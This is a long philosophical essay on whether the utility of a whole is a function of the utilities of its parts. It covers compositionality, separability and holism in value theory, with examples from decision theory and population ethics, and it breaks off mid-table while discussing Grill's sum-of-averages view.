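# Structural assumptions about utility in value theory: separability, atomism, invariance and nonrelativism

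## Utility, wholes and parts

Utility measures how good or desirable something is. Philosophers and economists apply it to flats, careers, health policies and entire possible histories of the world, nearly all of which have parts that can also be evaluated. Many theories of value therefore hold that the utility of a whole depends on the utilities of its parts. Utility is compositional if a single rule yields the utility of every whole from the utilities of its parts. In *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality*, Paul Weirich (2015) argues that one kind of utility is compositional. He separates this claim from stronger ones that often accompany it, such as that the rule is addition or that a part has the same utility wherever it occurs. These stronger claims are structural assumptions, which concern how values combine, whatever the things of value are.

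A choice between two flats in the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates these assumptions. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month; flat B is larger, in the suburbs, and costs £600. The renter gives A +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for rent, a total of −2. B gets −2, +3 and −1, a total of 0, so B wins. The renter then adds two more considerations, the commute and how late the alarm can go off, and gives A +1 and B −1 on each. A now totals 0 and B −2. The flats haven't changed, but A wins because the renter has counted location three times.

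Even the shorter table rests on several assumptions. The renter adds the scores, but could instead multiply them or let the worst score decide. A large flat gets +3 whether it is near the office or an hour away. Location is a single item, though it could be split into noise, shops and distance from work. The scores are also this renter's own, and a couple with a baby would give different ones.

### Two readings of "utility"

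How much these choices matter depends on what the numbers measure, and the meaning of "utility" has changed over time. John Broome's *'Utility'* (1999) traces the word from its ordinary sense of usefulness to Jeremy Bentham, who narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness. W. S. Jevons brought Bentham's sense into economics in the 1870s. Later economists used the word for the good itself rather than the tendency to produce it, so a person's utility came to mean how well off that person is.

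Economic theory also uses "utility" in a quite different, technical sense, which Broome sets out in *Lessons from economics*. Utility in this sense is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences, meaning that one thing has more utility than another if and only if the person prefers it. On this reading, the numbers show only the order of preference. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk has utilities of 3, 2 and 1 or, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, equally 100, 0 and −8.

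Whether utility is additive can then depend on which numbers we use to represent a person's preferences. An exercise in the same notes describes a person who cares only about wealth and height, and whose utility for a combination of the two is wealth multiplied by height. This utility function is not additive, but its logarithm is, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The logarithm also represents exactly the same preferences, because taking logarithms never changes which of two positive numbers is larger.

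Whether a ranking of wholes has an additive scale depends on the preferences themselves, and some rankings have none. The problem is with the numbers assigned to the parts. A theorist who starts from a ranking of wholes derives these numbers from the difference each part makes to that ranking, so they fit the whole because they were chosen to fit.

Utility can instead be a strength of desire or a degree of goodness, which exists independently of any ranking that may reveal it. For Weirich it is the strength of a rational ideal agent's desire that a proposition be true. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a similar notion, with the warning that "desire" must cover everything that moves a person, including duty and terror as well as appetite. Nor is utility in this sense the same as the person's own welfare, since a mother may knowingly take on hardship for her children's sake. Desire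 and goodness can therefore differ, but they behave alike for questions of composition. The parts and the whole each have a utility before anyone looks for a rule that connects them. There may be no such rule, or the rule may not be addition. Taking logarithms to make a multiplicative rule additive would misrepresent how much stronger one desire is than another. Compositionality is therefore a more substantial claim on the strength reading.

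The strength reading needs an account of what makes a desire's strength 5 and not 500. The best-known answer, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. They assign utility 0 to one reward and utility 1 to a better one. If a person is indifferent between a third reward and a lottery with a one-in-five chance of the better reward and a four-in-five chance of the worse, the third reward has utility 1/5. Once the zero and the unit are set, the person's choices among lotteries determine all the other utilities.

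Whether those numbers measure strength of desire, goodness, or only a taste for risk is disputed. Broome quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who saw nothing special in them, since one could use the square of the scale instead and describe the same person as maximising the expected value of its square root. Broome himself objects that if the scale measured a person's good, a sure hour of something good would be exactly as good for that person as an even gamble between two hours and none, and risk to one's good could never itself be bad. He also describes a better argument for the other side, that perhaps one amount of wellbeing exceeds another just when it counts for more in a weighing, and a gamble is one place where such weighing happens. Broome thinks this argument is weak without the support of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about the distribution of wellbeing among people. This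 dispute is about how to measure, while questions of composition require only that there be strengths or degrees for some method to measure.

### Wholes and their divisions

Anything can serve as a whole if it has parts that someone can evaluate. The parts of a basket of goods are its items, and the parts of a gamble are its possible outcomes with their probabilities. A life can be divided into days, or into health, friendships and work. Possible worlds are the most important wholes in decision theory, where a common method evaluates an option by the world that would result from choosing it. Weirich divides such a world into the option's consequences and all other events, but one could also divide it by people or by centuries.

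How we divide a whole into parts can settle a question of value. In *The value of living longer*, Broome compares two histories of a tiny country. In both, exactly two people are alive at every moment, and everyone always has the same level of wellbeing. The only difference is that each person lives twice as long in one history, so fewer people live in that history in all.

Suppose someone divides the two histories into moments and values each moment as if from a snapshot. The snapshots match at every moment, so any valuation based on them alone must find the histories equally good. Someone who divides the histories into lives can count longevity as a good, because the lives are long in one history and short in the other. Broome thinks it is plainly wrong to call the histories equally good. He grants that a determined opponent, whom he calls a separatist, could accept that they are and hold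 that how wellbeing is packaged into lives makes no difference. But the separatist needs an argument for that, and the snapshots cannot provide one because they do not show how long a life lasts. Anyone who claims that utility is compositional, or additive, must therefore also specify how the whole is divided into parts.

A division must also avoid overlaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a whole that consists of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30, for a total of 60. Each pair of these goods is also a part of the whole, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. Anyone who counts the pairs along with the single goods makes the same mistake as the renter did with the commute, and arrives at 180.

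### Utility alone and utility in context

The utility of a part can mean its isolated utility, which it has on its own, or its contextual utility, which it has given its surroundings. To a person who owns no other shoes, a left shoe alone is worth almost nothing, and so is a right shoe alone, but the pair might be worth 10. If the person already has the left shoe, the right shoe is worth about 10. The isolated utilities of the two shoes therefore sum to almost zero, far less than the utility of the pair. Adding the isolated utility of the left shoe to the contextual utility of the right shoe, given the left, produces the correct total.

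G. E. Moore, whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) began much of the modern discussion, assessed things in isolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he advised anyone who wanted to know what is good in itself to ask which things would be good if they existed by themselves. Context is harder to define because it may include several things, such as the person's beliefs. The news that you are going to live in a flat of 200 square metres may be unwelcome if it suggests a ruinous rent, even though you would always take the larger of two flats with the same rent and location. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "utility" only for how welcome the news is, and calls the contribution of the size itself a subvalue.

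Context may also include the rest of the whole, which raises a worry about circularity. In a review of Broome's book *Weighing Lives*, Garrett Cullity discusses Nelson Mandela, whose wellbeing in prison on Robben Island was low, but whose life went better as a whole, and better for him, because he triumphed over that adversity. Broome could reply that completing a long project can make the earlier effort good for the person at the time of the effort. The prison years would then have a much higher utility in context than alone. Cullity finds this hard to accept of years in prison. He also suspects that it reverses the order of explanation, since a valuer who reasons this way first judges the life as a whole and then assigns utilities to the years to fit that judgement. More generally, contextual utilities can explain the utility of a whole only if someone can find them without already knowing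 the utility of the whole.

A separate distinction divides intrinsic from instrumental value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) uses the standard example of money, which is good because it leads to other things, such as a house near a good school. These may in turn be good only for what they lead to. What is good for its own sake has intrinsic value. This may differ from isolated utility, since some philosophers hold that a thing can be good for its own sake because of its relations to other things. One of their examples is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, whose value they attribute to its history.

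The distinction also matters when adding up value. Instrumental value adds nothing to a total because it only reflects the value of what it leads to. A person who buys a hammer to hang a picture and counts both the hammer and the hung picture as gains has counted the same good twice.

### Five assumptions and one ambiguous word

Weirich distinguishes compositionality from five other assumptions. Additivity is the claim that the utility of a whole is the sum of the utilities of its parts. A supermarket bill is additive, but the value of the pair of shoes is not the sum of what each shoe is worth alone. Separability is the weaker claim that the ranking of the versions of a part stays the same whatever the rest of the whole is like. Most renters would rather pay £400 than £500 for any given flat, so rent is separable for them. Wine is not separable for a diner who wants red with beef and white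 with fish.

Atomism, in Weirich's sense, holds that the utility of a whole comes from indivisible parts. A family that rates each day of a holiday out of ten and judges the holiday by those ratings does not need atomism, since each day can be divided into hours. Under invariance, which Weirich calls invariantism, a part has the same utility in every context. A joke that delights the guests at a wedding and appals them at a funeral is a problem for this assumption. Under nonrelativism, a part's utility is not relative to an agent or to background considerations, so a garage could not be worth a great deal to a driver and nothing to the cyclist next door.

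According to Weirich, compositionality requires none of the five. The flats hint at why. Suppose the renter judges each flat by its worst score. Flat A then has a utility of −3 and flat B has −2, so the renter prefers B. This fixed rule derives each flat's utility from the scores of its parts without adding them. The cyclist and the driver could each apply the same rule to their own scores.

Weirich also observes that "value holism" may mean the denial of any of these assumptions, and the literature supports this. *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007) compares two holists who disagree, Moore and Jonathan Dancy. Moore gives up additivity but keeps invariance. He held that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. Dancy gives up invariance, because he holds that the value of a part may itself change from one whole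 to the next. If a person enjoys someone else's pain, on Moore's view the pleasure is as good as any other pleasure, but the whole made up of the pleasure and its object is bad enough to outweigh it. On Dancy's view, the pleasure is not good in that setting.

Definitions of "atomism" also vary. The 2004 article *Atomism About Value* defines it as the view that value comes ultimately from simple features whose contribution is the same in every context, which combines two ideas that Weirich separates. Raibley's *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* defines an atomist about a subject as someone who thinks it can be understood wholly through its parts and their intrinsic properties. A holist thinks that one must also consider the relations among the parts or properties of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* defines atomism as the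 view that a thing's value does not vary with its surroundings. Moore, one of the two holists in the 2007 comparison, is an atomist by that definition.

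## Compositionality: the utility of a whole as a function of the utilities of its parts

For a whole with two parts, compositionality is the claim that

U(x, y) = F(U(x), U(y)).

Here x and y are the parts, and (x, y) is the whole they form in that order. U is utility, so the left side is the utility of the whole. F is a function that takes two numbers, the utilities U(x) and U(y) of the parts, and returns exactly one number, the utility of the whole. For a whole with more parts, F takes one number for each part.

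Weight is compositional, and its F is addition. A 3-kilogram suitcase with 12 kilograms of clothes in it weighs 15 kilograms. On the usual view, sentence meaning is also compositional, but its F is not addition. According to Pagin and Westerståhl's *Compositionality*, John Buridan held in the fourteenth century that a sentence signifies the sum of what its non-logical words signify. They object that two sentences can have the same words but different meanings. "All dogs are mammals" and "All mammals are dogs" have the same sum, but only the first is true. Pagin and Westerståhl think medieval writers settled on addition because they had no general concept of a function.

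For any single whole, some function takes the utilities of the parts to the utility of the whole. Suppose that a picnic of bread and cheese is worth 7 to someone for whom the bread is worth 2 and the cheese 3. A function that assigns 7 to the pair (2, 3) fits this picnic. If the picnic were worth 70, a function that assigns 70 to the pair would fit it. Compositionality has content only because the same function F must work for every whole in some range, such as all the picnics this person might have.

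Two wholes can then be enough to refute compositionality. Ice cream is also worth 3 to this person, but bread with ice cream is worth only 4. F(2, 3) would have to equal both 7 and 4, which is impossible because a function has only one output for each input. In symbols, U(y₁) = U(y₂), but U(x, y₁) ≠ U(x, y₂).

The utility of a picnic is still a function of the food, since a rule that takes the items themselves as inputs can assign 7 to bread with cheese and 4 to bread with ice cream. Few people would deny that the same parts, arranged in the same way, always make a whole of the same utility, and this is enough for such a rule to exist. Compositionality is stronger because F takes only the utilities of the parts as inputs. Pagin and Westerståhl describe a parallel in the theory of meaning. If the rule for a sentence's meaning can take the words themselves as inputs as well as their meanings,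 and is otherwise unrestricted, no counterexample is possible, because replacing a word with a synonym always changes one of the inputs.

### Interchange of equals

The picnic violates interchange of equals, the principle that replacing a part with another of equal utility leaves the utility of the whole unchanged. This principle is easier to test than whether the utility of a whole is a function of the utilities of its parts. Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, gives the example of a shopper who exchanges a yogurt for another brand of the same utility. If the principle holds, the basket has the same utility as before. Weirich notes that interchange is equivalent to compositionality, and the proof is short.

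Suppose first that utility is compositional and that U(y₁) = U(y₂). Then F(U(x), U(y₁)) = F(U(x), U(y₂)), so the two wholes have equal utility. The same reasoning applies if we swap the first part instead.

For the other direction, suppose that equals are interchangeable. Let F(m, n) be the utility of any whole (x, y) with U(x) = m and U(y) = n. If there is no such whole, F(m, n) is undefined. We need to show that any two such wholes, (x, y) and (x′, y′), have the same utility. Replacing x with x′ in the first whole does not change its utility, because x and x′ have equal utility. Then replacing y with y′ does not change it either, for the same reason, and gives the second whole. The two wholes therefore have the same utility, so F(m, n) has a single value.

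This last step passes through the mixed whole (x′, y), which may not exist. The same problem arises for sentences. *Compositionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example that "likely" and "probable" mean much the same, but "Jacques is probable to leave" is arguably not a meaningful sentence. If a restaurant serves only two menus, soup with fish and salad with steak, a diner might value soup and salad at 2 each, fish and steak at 5 each, the first menu at 9 and the second at 6. No single swap turns one menu into the other, so interchange one part at a time never fails. But compositionality fails, since F(2, 5) would have to be both 9 and 6. Interchange and compositionality are equivalent again if interchange covers several swaps at once.

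Weirich adds a proviso that the new part must not interact with the remaining parts to generate an additional part. For example, the new yogurt might carry a coupon that, together with one already in the basket, earns a free coffee. The basket then improves only because coffee has been added to it. The proviso is reasonable but easy to abuse. Someone could protect compositionality from every counterexample by counting "going well together" as an extra part whenever a swap changes the total. A fair test therefore has to fix what counts as a part before the swap.

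The link with interchange also explains Weirich's argument in *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality*, which starts from a norm of indifference. He argues that if an ideal agent is indifferent between the consequences of two options when she considers only what each set of consequences implies, she should be indifferent, in the same way, between the worlds that would result from the options. In effect, this norm permits an interchange of equals in which the consequences are the part that changes. Weirich derives compositionality from the norm and the existence of utilities that respect such indifference.

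### When the claim is trivial

Interchange can never fail if no two versions of a part have the same utility, because the only replacement of equal utility is then the part itself. Pagin and Westerståhl similarly observe that a language without synonyms is compositional whatever its sentences mean. A language in which every expression has the same meaning is also trivially compositional, and so is a scale on which everything has the same utility.

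A person whose evaluations of parts never tie can therefore value wholes in any way and still satisfy compositionality. F may then be just a long list of inputs and outputs, and the list need not make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Crypto-English, a language exactly like English except that sentences that mean in English that elephants are grey mean in Crypto-English that Julius Caesar was murdered on the ides of March, and vice versa. If English is compositional, so is Crypto-English, because exchanging two outputs of a function leaves a function. Yet nobody could work out from the words "elephants", "are" and "grey" that the sentence is about Caesar. Likewise, if we took a compositional valuation of holidays and exchanged the scores 9 and 2 wherever they occurred as totals, the result would be absurd but still compositional.

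Weirich values compositionality partly because it makes the utility of a whole calculable from the utilities of its parts. The existence of a function F from the parts' utilities to the whole's does not guarantee this, because a valuer can calculate only with an F that someone can write down. Similarly, Pagin and Westerståhl point out that a language can respect every substitution of synonyms although no finite set of instructions specifies what its sentences mean.

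### Gloves and complementarity

Parts are complementary relative to a function when applying that function to their utilities does not give the utility of the whole. In an example from *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown 2020), a knife and a fork are complementary relative to addition, because each is of limited use alone but the two are very useful together. Such complementarity is compatible with compositionality if some other function of the parts' utilities does give the utility of the whole.

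The utility of two gloves together is not a function of their utilities in isolation. A left glove and a right glove are equally useful to someone who has no other. Suppose that two gloves for the same hand are worth 2 and a matched pair is worth 10. Replacing the right glove of a matched pair with a second left one then lowers the utility of the whole from 10 to 2 but leaves the isolated utilities of the parts unchanged. Any formula that takes only those utilities as inputs, whether it adds them, multiplies them or does something more elaborate, would therefore assign both pairs the same utility.

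A left glove and a right glove can still have equal utility if each is valued by the pairs it might form, rather than as if no other glove would ever turn up. Weirich suggests that a rational ideal agent may value a single glove this way, weighting the possible pairs by their probabilities. If the next glove is as likely to be a left as a right, a left glove is worth half of 2 plus half of 10, which is 6. A right glove is also worth 6, so F(6, 6) would have to be both 2 and 10.

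The counterexample depends on the tie. In Weirich's own version, two right gloves rank above two left ones. If these pairs are worth 4 and 2, a right glove alone is worth 7 and a left glove 6, and a function fits all the pairs: F(6, 6) = 2, F(7, 7) = 4, and F(6, 7) = F(7, 6) = 10. But it fits only because there are so few wholes to consider. If a left glove comes with a bar of chocolate that adds 1 to the utility of whatever it accompanies, the two together are worth 7, the same as a plain right glove. Adding a plain left glove to the right glove makes a whole worth 10, while adding one to the left glove with chocolate makes a whole worth 3, so F(7, 6) would have to equal both 10 and 3. A more promising repair replaces the isolated utilities with contextual ones.

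Many familiar examples of organic unity do less damage to compositionality than the gloves, at least as people usually present them. Brown mentions a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists. Adding up the players' scores cannot explain this, but a function could assign a higher output to the mediocre players' scores than to the stars'. A counterexample to compositionality would require two teams whose players match one for one in individual ability but that play unequally well, and such teams are easy to imagine. Heathwood (2013) observes in *Organic Unities* that an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. This example alone refutes only addition, but an equally ugly patch that ruined the same painting would refute compositionality as well.

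Moore's first example, which Heathwood also describes, can be extended in the same way. Moore held that a beautiful object nobody sees and bare consciousness each have little value, but that consciousness of a beautiful object has a great deal. Suppose a snail's faint pleasure has exactly as much value as the unseen object. Consciousness of the snail's pleasure is presumably not a great good. If so, replacing one part with another of equal value can change the value of the whole, and the example counts against the view that the value of a whole is any function of the values of its parts.

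### Divisions and arrangements

Utility may be compositional for one division of a whole and not for another, just as the meaning of a sentence is compositional for its words but not for its letters. In "The dog barks", replacing "dog" with "hound" preserves the meaning, or nearly so. Letters have no meaning of their own, so they are all equal in this respect, yet replacing the "d" with an "h" gives "The hog barks", which means something different.

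Similarly, if Broome's two histories of a tiny country are not equally good, their value is not compositional when we divide the histories into moments, though it may be when we divide them into lives.

Compositionality can also hold for a finer division of a whole and fail for a coarser one. Suppose someone values a day by the average of its hours and a holiday by its single best hour. The utility of the holiday is a function of the utilities of its hours, since F picks the highest, but it is not a function of the utilities of its days. A day whose hours all have utility 6 and a day split evenly between hours of 2 and hours of 10 both average 6, but exchanging one for the other can change the utility of the holiday's best hour.

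The order of F's inputs can affect its value. Weirich's example is an introductory logic course and an advanced one, which are better taken in that order. If the introductory course is worth 3 and the advanced course 5, F(3, 5) might be 9 and F(5, 3) only 6. F can distinguish the two sequences because the courses have different utilities. If each were worth 4, the input would be (4, 4) in either order, so the two sequences would have to be equally good.

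Letting F depend on the order of the parts is also enough to deal with a well-known objection to adding up the moments of a life. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), J. David Velleman compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in contentment with a life that runs the other way. The sums of momentary wellbeing are equal, but he thinks most people would judge the improving life better. An F that gives more weight to later moments, or to upward trends, also ranks the improving life higher.

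Velleman's example of two marriages is a harder case for compositionality. In one life, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows at once. In the other, the first marriage matures after ten troubled years and becomes happy. The person is equally well off at each moment in both lives, so any function of the momentary utilities must give the two lives the same value. Velleman nevertheless prefers the second life, because its bad years become the foundation of later happiness, while in the first they are wasted.

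One reply is that the life with the divorce contains an extra unfulfilled desire, the desire to succeed in the first marriage. Velleman therefore adds an equally strong early desire to start afresh with someone else. Each life now fulfils one of the two desires and frustrates the other, and he still prefers the one in which the early efforts pay off. Someone who cares only about how a life feels from day to day will not share this preference. But Velleman needs only that such preferences are reasonable, since a structural principle that held for all values would rule them out.

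The two lives differ in how their parts are connected, which is more complex than their order. Theories of meaning allow for such differences. "Old men and women" can mean old men together with women of any age, or old people of both sexes, although the words and their order are the same. Pagin and Westerståhl's definition therefore assigns a separate function to each grammatical construction. A theory of value could similarly have one function for troubles that lead to a success and another for troubles that merely precede it.

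But the claim may then become empty again, because if every whole counts as having its own arrangement, every whole can have its own function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar proof about languages, that nearly any assignment of meanings becomes compositional if we are free to replace the rules of grammar. Linguists can prevent this by appealing to independent evidence about grammar. A theorist of value would need some comparable reason to say that two wholes are arranged differently when their parts have the same utilities in the same order.

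### The holism that compositionality excludes

Compositionality contradicts only one form of value holism, the view that the utilities of the parts, taken in their order, do not determine the utility of the whole. Moore's denial of additivity is compatible with compositionality, because F need not be addition. Dancy's denial of invariance is also compatible with it, because the utilities that the parts have in a given whole may determine the utility of that whole even if the utility of a part changes from one whole to the next.

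Chappell (2011), in *Value Holism*, comes much closer to the excluded view. He rejects defining the value of a life as a function of the values of its moments, and proposes evaluating the whole life directly. But some of his evidence is compatible with such a function. He argues that a 25-year-old should prefer dying at 75 to an even gamble between dying immediately and living to 125. A function on which later decades add less value than earlier ones implies the same preference, and Chappell accepts that his opponents need not simply add up the values of moments.

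Chappell also discusses an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in which people held their hands in very cold water for 60 seconds. In a second trial, they did the same and then kept their hands in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial. Chappell accepts their judgement that the extra 30 seconds made the experience better overall, and counts this in favour of holism. But people's judgements of such episodes depend largely on the worst moment and the last one. The average utility of those two moments is a function of the utilities of the moments, so the preference for the longer trial is compatible with compositionality.

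Chappell's point about repetition is stronger. The value of having a child, for example, may depend on whether a person has already achieved a similar good. Heathwood reports a case of repetition that no choice of F can accommodate. Two lives have the same number of days, and each day in one is worth as much as the corresponding day in the other. The days are suitably varied in one life and all spent doing the same thing in the other. If each day is worth 8, F takes the same string of 8s as input for both lives, so it must assign them the same value.

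Critics reply that variety is good mainly for its effects, because monotony is boring. But boredom would lower the utilities of the monotonous days, which are by stipulation as high as those of the varied days. So the critics must mean that people forget this stipulation when they judge the case. Anyone who remembers it and still prefers the varied life must deny that the utility of a life is a function of the utilities of its days.

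## Separability: whether each part contributes independently of the rest

Separability is the assumption that a better version of a part makes the whole better, whatever the other parts are like. When two flats have the same rent, a renter can usually ignore the rent and compare everything else. Someone choosing a career would like to ignore the past in the same way, since it is the same whichever career they choose. Both shortcuts depend on separability. Weirich is interested in separability because it simplifies decisions. If a world's future is separable from its past, a person can rank options by the futures they lead to, without considering the past.

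### Agreement and constancy

Weirich defines separability as agreement between two rankings, one of the versions of a part and one of the wholes that contain them. In a whole with two parts, x is separable from y if, for every y and every two versions x and x′ of the first part,

U(x) ≥ U(x′) if and only if U(x, y) ≥ U(x′, y).

Other writers use a definition that needs only the ranking of wholes. If we hold y fixed and vary x, the ranking of the wholes gives a ranking of the versions of x, conditional on that y. On this definition, x is separable from y if the conditional ranking is the same for every y. Weirich's example is a diner who ranks four sandwiches, from worst to best, as beef, beef with cheese, ham, and ham with cheese. The diner prefers cheese to no cheese with either meat, so cheese is separable from meat, regardless of what the diner thinks of cheese on its own.

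Weirich's pepper example shows how the definitions can differ. Less pepper tastes better than more on its own, but two dashes taste better than one on either a carrot salad or a beet salad. Pepper is separable by the constancy definition, because its conditional ranking is the same for both salads. It isn't separable by the agreement definition, because that ranking is the reverse of the ranking of pepper alone. Agreement implies constancy, since conditional rankings that all match one ranking must match each other.

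The definitions coincide for a theorist who, like Broome, defines the ranking of parts by the ranking of wholes. "Two dashes are better than one" then means that two dashes make a better salad. Weirich avoids this approach because the shortcut is meant to save effort, and a person who must rank whole worlds in order to rank their futures saves none. On the strength reading of utility, definition also does not settle whether the two rankings agree.

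Parts can affect one another and still be separable. Years of training make tennis more enjoyable for a professional, so the past raises the value of future matches. But a future that is better because it contains enjoyable tennis also makes the world better, so the ranking of futures still agrees with the ranking of worlds. Separability fails for gloves because a right glove is the better addition to a left one and vice versa, so no ranking of single gloves could agree with the ranking of pairs in both cases. It fails even if a left and a right glove have different utilities, although a function of those utilities may then give the utilities of the pairs.

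### Weak, strong and metric separability

When options have three or more parts, weak and strong separability can differ. A ranking is weakly separable if each single part is separable from the rest, and strongly separable if every set of parts is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a renter who, at £500 a month, prefers a central flat of 50 square metres to a beach flat of 40, but at £400 prefers the beach flat. These preferences are consistent with weak separability, because the flats in each pair differ in both size and location, but they violate strong separability, because the ranking of combinations of size and location depends on the rent.

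A ranking can satisfy the weak condition and still violate the strong one. Suppose someone ranks temporary jobs only by total pay, which is the hourly rate times the hours plus a bonus. Raising any one of these three improves the job, whatever the other two are. For 10 hours of work, a rate of £10 with a £300 bonus pays £400, while a rate of £20 with a £100 bonus pays £300. For 30 hours, the first pays £600 and the second £700. The better combination of rate and bonus therefore depends on the hours. The difference matters because a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu links an additive scale to strong separability.

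Both conditions concern only order. Weirich calls this ordinal separability and contrasts it with metric separability, which also requires the size of a part's contribution to stay the same. Suppose that no apples, one apple and two apples are worth 0, 4 and 6 to someone who has no bananas. With five bananas added, the same person values the three combinations at 10, 11 and 12. More apples are better in both cases, so apples are ordinally separable from bananas. They are not metrically separable, because the first apple adds 4 without bananas and 1 with them.

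The difference affects how a person ranks gambles. If the person evaluates gambles by their expected utility, then without bananas a sure apple (expected utility 4) is better than an even chance of two apples or none (expected utility 3). With five bananas, both options have an expected utility of 11, so they are equally good. Weirich notes that some economists reserve "separable" for the metric kind, and on their definition apples and bananas are not separable.

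### Separability and compositionality

If each part is separable from the rest, utility is compositional. To prove this for two parts, suppose that U(x) = U(x′). Then U(x) ≥ U(x′), so by separability U(x, y) ≥ U(x′, y). Since U(x′) ≥ U(x) as well, U(x′, y) ≥ U(x, y), so the two wholes have the same utility. The same argument applies to y. Replacing a part with one of equal utility therefore never changes the utility of the whole, which is equivalent to compositionality if every combination of parts exists. With more parts, we can replace them one at a time, so weak separability is enough. The resulting function F, which takes the utilities of the parts to the utility of the whole, is strictly increasing, so raising the utility of any one part raises the utility of the whole.

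The proof depends on the agreement definition. Suppose a second diner finds one dash of pepper and two dashes equally good alone, but prefers two on any salad. This diner's conditional ranking of pepper is the same for every salad, yet replacing one dash with two improves the salad, even though the two amounts are equally good alone.

Separability in one direction is not enough either. Suppose a walker is choosing boots and a train ticket. Cheap boots (x₁) have utility 1 and good boots (x₂) have utility 2. A ticket to the coast (y₁) and a ticket to the mountains (y₂) each have utility 1 on their own. The combinations have these utilities:

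| | Coast (1) | Mountains (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap boots (1) | 1 | 3 |
| Good boots (2) | 2 | 4 |

Good boots are better than cheap ones at either destination, so boots are separable from tickets. But compositionality fails, because the tickets have equal utility on their own but not when combined with the same boots. F(1, 1) would have to be both 1, for cheap boots at the coast, and 3, for cheap boots in the mountains. As Weirich points out, one-sided separability does guarantee that the utility of the whole is a function of the utility of x and of y itself. The walker can therefore calculate the value of a trip from the destination and the utility of the boots.

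Compositionality doesn't imply separability. Suppose the utility of a whole is the absolute difference between the utilities of its two parts, F(u, v) = |u − v|, and each part has several versions with utility 1 and several with utility 3. Swapping versions of equal utility never changes the utility of the whole, since F depends only on the two numbers. But raising the first part's utility from 1 to 3 raises the whole's from 0 to 2 if the second part has utility 1, and lowers it from 2 to 0 if the second part has utility 3.

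In a more realistic example from Weirich, a rich person with poor security becomes slightly richer, the newspapers report it, and the risk of kidnapping rises. The extra wealth makes the person worse off overall, though with good security it would have made them better off. The utility of wealth and security together may still be a function of their separate utilities. But a person who doesn't know how good their security is can't decide whether to want the money just from knowing that such a function exists. If wealth were separable from security, they could decide without knowing how good their security is.

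### Populations and average welfare

Much of the debate over separability in ethics concerns populations, where the parts are people's lives. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a theory of the value of populations separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z,

X + Z is better than Y + Z if and only if X is better than Y.

X + Z is the population made up of everyone in X and everyone in Z. The condition implies that our choice should not depend on people who would exist at the same level of welfare whichever option we choose. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, satisfies the condition because Z adds the same amount to both totals.

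Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, violates separability. On this view, one person at welfare 6 is better than two people at 5. But if ten people at welfare 1 are added to each population, the averages become about 1.45 and 1.67, so the population with two people at 5 is now better. The violation depends on the two original populations differing in size. When the number of people is fixed, raising anyone's welfare raises the average no matter how the others fare.

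Compositionality holds if we divide the population into individuals, since the average is a function of their welfare levels, but not if we divide it into groups and value each group by its average. For example, a group of one person at 5 has the same value as a group of two people at 5. Adding ten people at 1 to each gives averages of about 1.36 and 1.67, so exchanging one group for the other changes the value of the whole. Calculating the overall average also requires the size of each group, which is not part of the group's utility.

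The best-known argument for separability here is the Egyptology objection. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears 2023) traces it to Jeff McMahan and, in its Egyptian form, to Derek Parfit. Suppose a couple could have a child whose welfare would be 5. If everyone else who ever lives has an average welfare of 4, the child raises the average. If archaeologists then find that the ancient Egyptians were so numerous and happy that the others' average is really 6, the child lowers it. On the average view, the couple's decision should therefore depend in part on Egyptology. That seems absurd, since nothing the couple does can affect the Egyptians.

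Full separability between all individuals removes the problem, but the objection doesn't require it. Tarsney and colleagues describe a relational egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad between people who trade with each other or share a political community, and so may think it matters whether a child would be much worse off than the neighbours. This view also violates separability, and one can disagree with it, but it isn't absurd in the way that consulting Egyptologists is. The example of the Egyptians supports separability only between lives that have no morally significant connection.

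The egalitarian may have to give up more than the averager does. Suppose Ann and Ben have welfare 2, and Cat and Dan have welfare 8. In one world, Ann trades only with Ben, and Cat only with Dan. In another, Ann trades only with Cat, and Ben only with Dan. Everyone has the same welfare in both worlds, but the egalitarian thinks the second is worse, so no function of the four welfare levels can give that ranking. As with Velleman's two marriages, compositionality holds only if we can use different functions for different connections between the parts. This is fairly well justified here, because we can find out who trades with whom without first asking which world is better.

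Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, tries to keep the appeal of averaging without making the value of having a child today depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. He observes that many of us don't seem to care how many future people there are, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and the population continues. He proposes averaging the lifetime welfare of the people born in each period, then adding up the averages. A child born now then affects only the average for its own period. Tarsney and colleagues reply that being born at the same time is a weak connection. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have had to consider the welfare of Egyptians across the Atlantic, of whom she could know nothing. If animals count, a couple today might have reason to avoid having a happy child in a year when cicadas hatch, because the child would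 have less effect on the average among so many births.

They also give an example in which Grill's view ranks an outcome that is worse for everyone as the better one. Three people, i, j and k, exist in both outcomes, and j's birth moves from the earlier period to the later one.

| | Earlier period | Later period | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | j at 21, k at 31 (average 26) | i at 11 (average 11) | 37 |
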